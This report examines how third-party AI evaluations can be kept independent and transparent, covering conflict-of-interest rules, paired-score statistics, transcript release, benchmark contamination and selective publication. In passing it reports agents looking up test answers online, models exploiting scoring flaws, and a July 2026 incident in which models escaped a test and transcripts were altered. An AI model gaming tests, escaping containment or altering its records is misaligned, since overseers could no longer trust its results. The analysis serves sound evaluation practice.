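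Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious loopholes. For example, the checklist covers whether any evaluation staff work for the company or its direct competitors at the same time, but not whether they did so last month or hope to do so next month. Bak-Coleman points out that *PNAS*, a scientific journal, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

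Bak-Coleman's examples come from real evaluations. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment, yet the answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was "No". Another METR employee contributed to the report on four companies soon after leaving OpenAI, and the checklist for that report did not show it. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the Anthropic case, so METR had disclosed more than the checklist required. Another evaluator could have answered the checklist truthfully and still hidden the same conflict.

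AEF-1 also restricts competitors less than the company under evaluation. It would require an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns shares in it, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could keep working inside OpenAI. The investment does not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule than AEF-1's for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Members with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

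Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could add questions about past employment, consulting, job offers and close relatives' interests without making the form much longer. Banning everyone with such ties would be a mistake, because many of the people who understand these models best have worked for the companies that make them. But someone negotiating for a job at the company should probably step aside until the evaluation is over.

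Independent funding is a more reliable protection than a form. METR depends mainly on donations and refuses those from employees of the leading AI companies. It uses many free tokens from the companies, including for research, but losing them would be much less serious than losing its income.

Bak-Coleman lists an evaluator's hope of being invited back among AEF-1's weaknesses, though no standard can do much about that. Transluce intends to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader and deeper access, but the two have not settled the details. Transluce's six-week pilot ends in January, so OpenAI may well be deciding how much more to show Transluce while it reads what Transluce wants to publish.

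## How should evaluation results and test questions be shared?

An evaluator with permission to publish still has to decide how much detail to release. A test produces four layers of data, shown in the table, and each lets outsiders check something they can't check using the layers above it.

| Layer | What an outsider can check | What its release can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Summary scores | Whether a claim matches the reported figure | Very little |
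| Result for each question | Whether a gap between two models is more than chance, and where each model fails | Little, unless someone can match the results to a model's saved answers |
| Full transcripts | Whether the grader worked, and whether the model cheated, refused or lacked a tool | The test, because transcripts contain its questions; also any secrets or dangerous methods in them |
| Test questions and answers | Whether the questions are fair and the answers right | The test, once a model trains on them |

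### Two models and 500 questions

Suppose two models take the same 500-question test, and the first scores 80% and the second 84%. The 4-point gap could be luck, because a different set of similar questions would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures how large such variation typically is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. With only the two totals, a reader can calculate:

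standard error of the gap = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.43 points

The gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. Researchers usually want at least 1.96 before they rule out chance, so the totals don't show that the second model is better.

Now suppose the evaluator also publishes which questions each model got right. Both models were right on 390 questions and wrong on 70. Only the second was right on 30, and only the first on 10. The 460 questions on which they agreed say nothing about which is better, and the other 40 favour the second model by three to one. The calculation for paired results uses the share of questions on which the models differed, here 40 out of 500, or 0.08:

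standard error of the paired gap = √((0.08 − 0.04²) ÷ 500) ≈ 1.25 points

The same 4-point gap is now about 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the second model is better at questions of this kind. The evaluator can make this calculation possible without revealing any questions, by sharing a file with 500 numbered rows and a one or a zero for each model in every row.

Question-level results don't always lead to a firmer conclusion. If the second model alone had been right on 84 questions and the first alone on 64, the totals would be the same and the paired gap would still be only 1.6 standard errors. But pairing usually helps, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Without pairing, two models that score around 50% on a test of 164 questions must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found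 that pairing can often detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments.

The details can also weaken a conclusion. Many tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. If the same were true of the 500 questions, the paired gap would shrink from 3.2 standard errors to about one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Readers can correct for grouped questions only if the evaluator says which ones belong together.

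### What transcripts can reveal

A score of zero may mean that the model failed or that nobody graded its work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents, released the records needed to tell which. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 test runs, which cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs. The team read some of the logs with an AI model's help and found agents that had looked up a test's answers online instead of solving the task, and others that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. It also found that one of its own agent programs had test tasks among its worked examples, and withdrew that program's results.

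It missed other errors, which an outsider found a year later. On HAL's test of airline customer service, a general-purpose agent program scored 13 points lower than one written for the test, across nine models and the 41 tasks that involved the airline's database. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports that the grader ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way. The general program often ended its conversations differently, so the grader scored only 51% of its attempts and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded every attempt by the test's own rule, the general program's score rose from 30% to 43% and the two programs tied.

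Liu did this without running a model. The HAL team confirmed the error within five weeks and added a warning to the leaderboard, but left the old numbers in place. The case is a good argument for releasing transcripts, because summary scores could not have exposed the mistake and question-level results would have shown only a suspicious number of zeros.

Transcripts can also contain errors. Liu found that in 68% of the 2,334 airline records, the software had listed actions by the grader as the agent's. In 58 of these records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution. Someone who trained a model on these records, or counted the actions in them, would mistake some of the grader's actions for the agent's.

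Long transcripts may also contain secrets that nobody meant to publish. *Soei* (2026) describes a search of one developer's AI coding agent logs, in which 16 of 45 sessions contained text that looked like passwords or access keys. The agents had repeated some of it in their own messages. Test environments usually contain fewer real secrets than a developer's computer, but transcripts of agents working inside a company could easily have the same problem. Automatically filtering out such text before storing a transcript would be safer than doing so just before publication.

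### Five ways to know the answer already

Contamination means a model gets information about a test's answers by some route other than the ability being tested. It can raise scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a small model on ordinary examples and another on a mixture that included six whole tests. The second copy scored 10.8 points higher on average, well over twice the gap between the two models in the worked example.

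The usual remedy for benchmark contamination is a held-out test set. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping questions secret blocks only the first of five routes by which contamination can occur.

| How the answer reaches the model | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| It trains on the question | Someone posts the test on a public website | Keep the questions secret |
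| It trains on the question's source | A secret medical test draws on published case reports | Write questions that combine several sources |
| It trains on later news | A "forecast" is about something that has already happened | Ask about events after training ends |
| It trains on very similar questions | The model fails if the names or numbers change | Vary the questions and compare the scores |
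| It finds the answer during the test | An agent searches the web for it | Block the network and read the transcripts |

The last route depends on the individual run, so the people who wrote the test cannot rule it out for everyone who uses it. Only the evaluator can say whether the agent had internet access and whether anyone read the transcripts. Reading the transcripts may not be enough, because Angulo and colleagues note that some transcripts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test contained alterations. The evaluator also needs some monitoring that the model cannot access.

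Adding a canary string is an easy way to make it safer to put test material online. The string is a unique piece of text that a test's creators attach to every copy. Developers can search their training data for it and remove the documents that contain it. If a model can recite the string, it has probably trained on at least one document containing it. But according to *Excess Separability* (2026), four popular tests (ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU) have no canary. Canaries also depend on cooperation, because anyone who wants to train on a test can delete the string.

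*AgentFairBench* (2026) uses the same canary string in its public files and its secret questions. If a model recites the string and its developer never had access to the public files, the secret questions must have leaked. But most developers collect text from public websites, so a recited string will rarely show whether the secret questions leaked. Using a different string for each set would make this easier to tell.

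The other precaution is encryption. HAL encrypts its transcripts and publishes the program that decrypts them. Anyone can still read them, but software that gathers training data from the web will normally collect only the encrypted version. This guards against accidental training on the transcripts, but a developer who wants to cheat can still decrypt them.

*Excess Separability* also recommends making a matched twin of a test. The test's developers would set aside a random share of the questions when they create it, and release them only on request, to people who agree not to pass them on. If a model did much better on the public questions than on the twin, contamination would be the likely reason. This seems the most useful of these ideas for external researchers, because they could check a model for contamination without seeing its training data.

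### FrontierMath and its owner

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The next month, OpenAI reported a record score on it for its o3 model. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the test, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to this in January 2025, and by 21 January Fortune was covering the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

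Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

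OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately. He added that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but the arrangement gave outsiders no way to check. A company can gain from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that does best on similar problems. The other developers did not have this access, so comparing their models with OpenAI's was unfair even if OpenAI never took advantage of it.

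Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Its *Support us* page lists donors with dates and amounts, including $70,000 from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. Disclosure and outside money both help, and so would have a written ban on training on the data.

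The held-out set is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. OpenAI gets those 50 problems without the solutions, but its staff and models could solve some of them. If Epoch published the result for each held-out problem, OpenAI could also look up its model's answers and learn which were right. With only 50 problems, the standard error for a model that scores 25% is about 6 percentage points, so comparing scores on the set would expose extreme inflation but could easily miss modest inflation.

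### What a report should state

Even an honestly reported score is hard to interpret if readers don't know how the evaluator got it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to begin with the claim a test supports. A test might estimate the most a model can do, compare several models under equal conditions, or measure how well safeguards resist attack. The report should then describe the tasks, the exact system tested, the time and token limits, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, and the checks for problems such as contamination, refusals and cheating.

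The guidance gives examples of why this matters. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successful runs and excluded those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring. In a test of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the limit. Reporting only METR's first estimate would have overstated the model's ability, while reporting only the 10-million-token result would have understated the ability measured in the hacking test.

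OpenAI's list does not include question-level results or transcripts. Its checks for cheating depend on someone having read the transcripts, so readers who can't see them must trust the evaluator. The list also makes every item subject to confidentiality. It is still a sensible minimum for a report's prose, and more demanding than current practice. Angulo and colleagues had two people code what system cards, papers and outside evaluations disclosed. Only 13% of 38 documents fully described how the evaluators had drawn out the model's performance, and none addressed all five routes of contamination. The two coders often disagreed, so these percentages are rough.

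Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each score, on which "unknown" is an acceptable answer. This rule is especially good for outsiders, because an evaluator who cannot inspect a closed model's training data would otherwise have to guess whether it contained the test. Answering "unknown" also shows which questions only the company can answer.

Shared formats make missing information easier to notice. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe *Every Eval Ever*, a common file format and public collection of results that they say covers 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. Each record shows whether the developer or someone else ran the test, and which settings they used. An optional second file can hold every question, answer and score, or an agent's full transcript. The format also keeps conflicting results side by side. Evaluators reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the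 same LLaMA model on the same test because they used different testing software.

Contributors can leave out most of the details, which is probably why the collection has grown so quickly, but many records therefore contain little more than a score. Companies could make the collection much more useful by contributing the question-level file for every test whose questions are already public. This would take very little work and wouldn't expose any new questions.

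### When the result itself is dangerous

Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish, and even a summary of an alarming result could tell malicious people which model to use.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from March 2025, sorts information from biological tests into three groups. The public would normally get the research question, general methods, main findings, limitations and a harmless example task. Trusted networks, which include government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers, would also get detailed methods and the full analysis. A model's specific weaknesses, its biological training data and private test sets would go only to those who need them, such as the developer or a government agency.

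The name of the tested model is normally public, unless the report would reveal a weakness that people could exploit. In that case, the developer and the government would hear first. The public could learn more once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months. The time limit is valuable because the developer might never fix the weakness.

According to the brief, some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The brief also allows researchers to keep most of the details private when a model has crossed a danger threshold. Both ideas are reasonable, but together they would give the public detailed evidence for reassuring results and little more than a risk level for alarming ones. An outside expert with access to the full record should therefore check that the published risk level is fair.

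*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar division for models that companies use to do their own research. The public would get summaries of what these models can do, how they are used and what safeguards apply. Regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details, under confidentiality agreements where necessary. Companies would report scores on a few public tests after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Some facts, such as which released models an internal model is related to, could become public after a short delay.

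Charnock and colleagues concede that this cannot fully remove companies' fear for their reputations, because a regulator may dislike what it reads. That fear could do more harm than a lack of publicity. If a company must report every worrying result but has no duty to run the tests, it can most easily avoid bad news by not testing. Staff may also stop writing down their doubts. A better rule would require certain tests regardless of what they might find, and make a company say publicly when it has skipped one. Companies would also have less reason to avoid testing if they could first report an alarming result to a regulator in confidence, with a deadline for a public summary.

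### Tests that nobody hears about

Selective publication can make a model look safer even if every published figure is true. Suppose a model deceives users in 20% of cases, and a company measures this with five sets of 500 questions each. Chance alone will make the five results differ by a point or two. If the company publishes only the lowest, the published rate will average about 18%. With more sets, or sets that differ in difficulty, the distortion could be much larger.

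*Rigor in AI* (2025) reports that AI researchers are less likely to report negative results than positive ones. Brundage and colleagues point out that people who rely on public information can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding. *Rigor in AI* recommends pre-registration, in which researchers record what they will test and report before they begin. Medical researchers have long done this for trials, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites a pre-registration protocol designed for AI evaluations.

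Companies should have to disclose completed safety tests that went badly, at least in summary. It is harder to write a rule for abandoned tests, because many runs fail from a bug or a missing file, and publishing all of them would bury the important ones. A workable rule would cover only tests that a company or evaluator had planned to use as evidence about safety. They would register each test in advance and, if they stopped it early, publish the date and the reason. A company could still invent a reason, but a long list of tests that stopped just after the first results would look suspicious.

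The same rule should apply to outside evaluations. In METR's project with four AI companies, any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise for embedded assessments, in which a company could block publication of the findings but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the work. This would reveal very little, and it would make it much more embarrassing for a company to withdraw quietly.

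### May a company keep a record of an outsider's tests?

Bucknall and colleagues warn that an evaluator's secret questions could reach training data, and logs are one way this could happen. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said evaluators testing a model before release could ask it to retain none of their data, but that this was not always technically possible for new models. Zhipu AI said it would ask evaluators whether it could keep relevant records. Neither company firmly promised not to keep evaluators' data, and evaluators often most want to test the unreleased models for which OpenAI may be unable to comply.

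Companies have good reasons to keep logs, which can reveal a stolen login or settle a dispute about what a model did. A company could keep them without exposing the test by encrypting the evaluator's prompts and the model's replies with a key that it cannot use alone. It would open the logs only if there were specific signs of misuse, tell the evaluator when it did, and delete them after a fixed period. The contract should also forbid the company to use the logs for training or show them to the teams that build its models. To settle disagreements about results, the company could keep only a hash of each transcript and let the evaluator hold the full text. If the evaluator later published a transcript, anyone with the hash could confirm that nobody had changed it.
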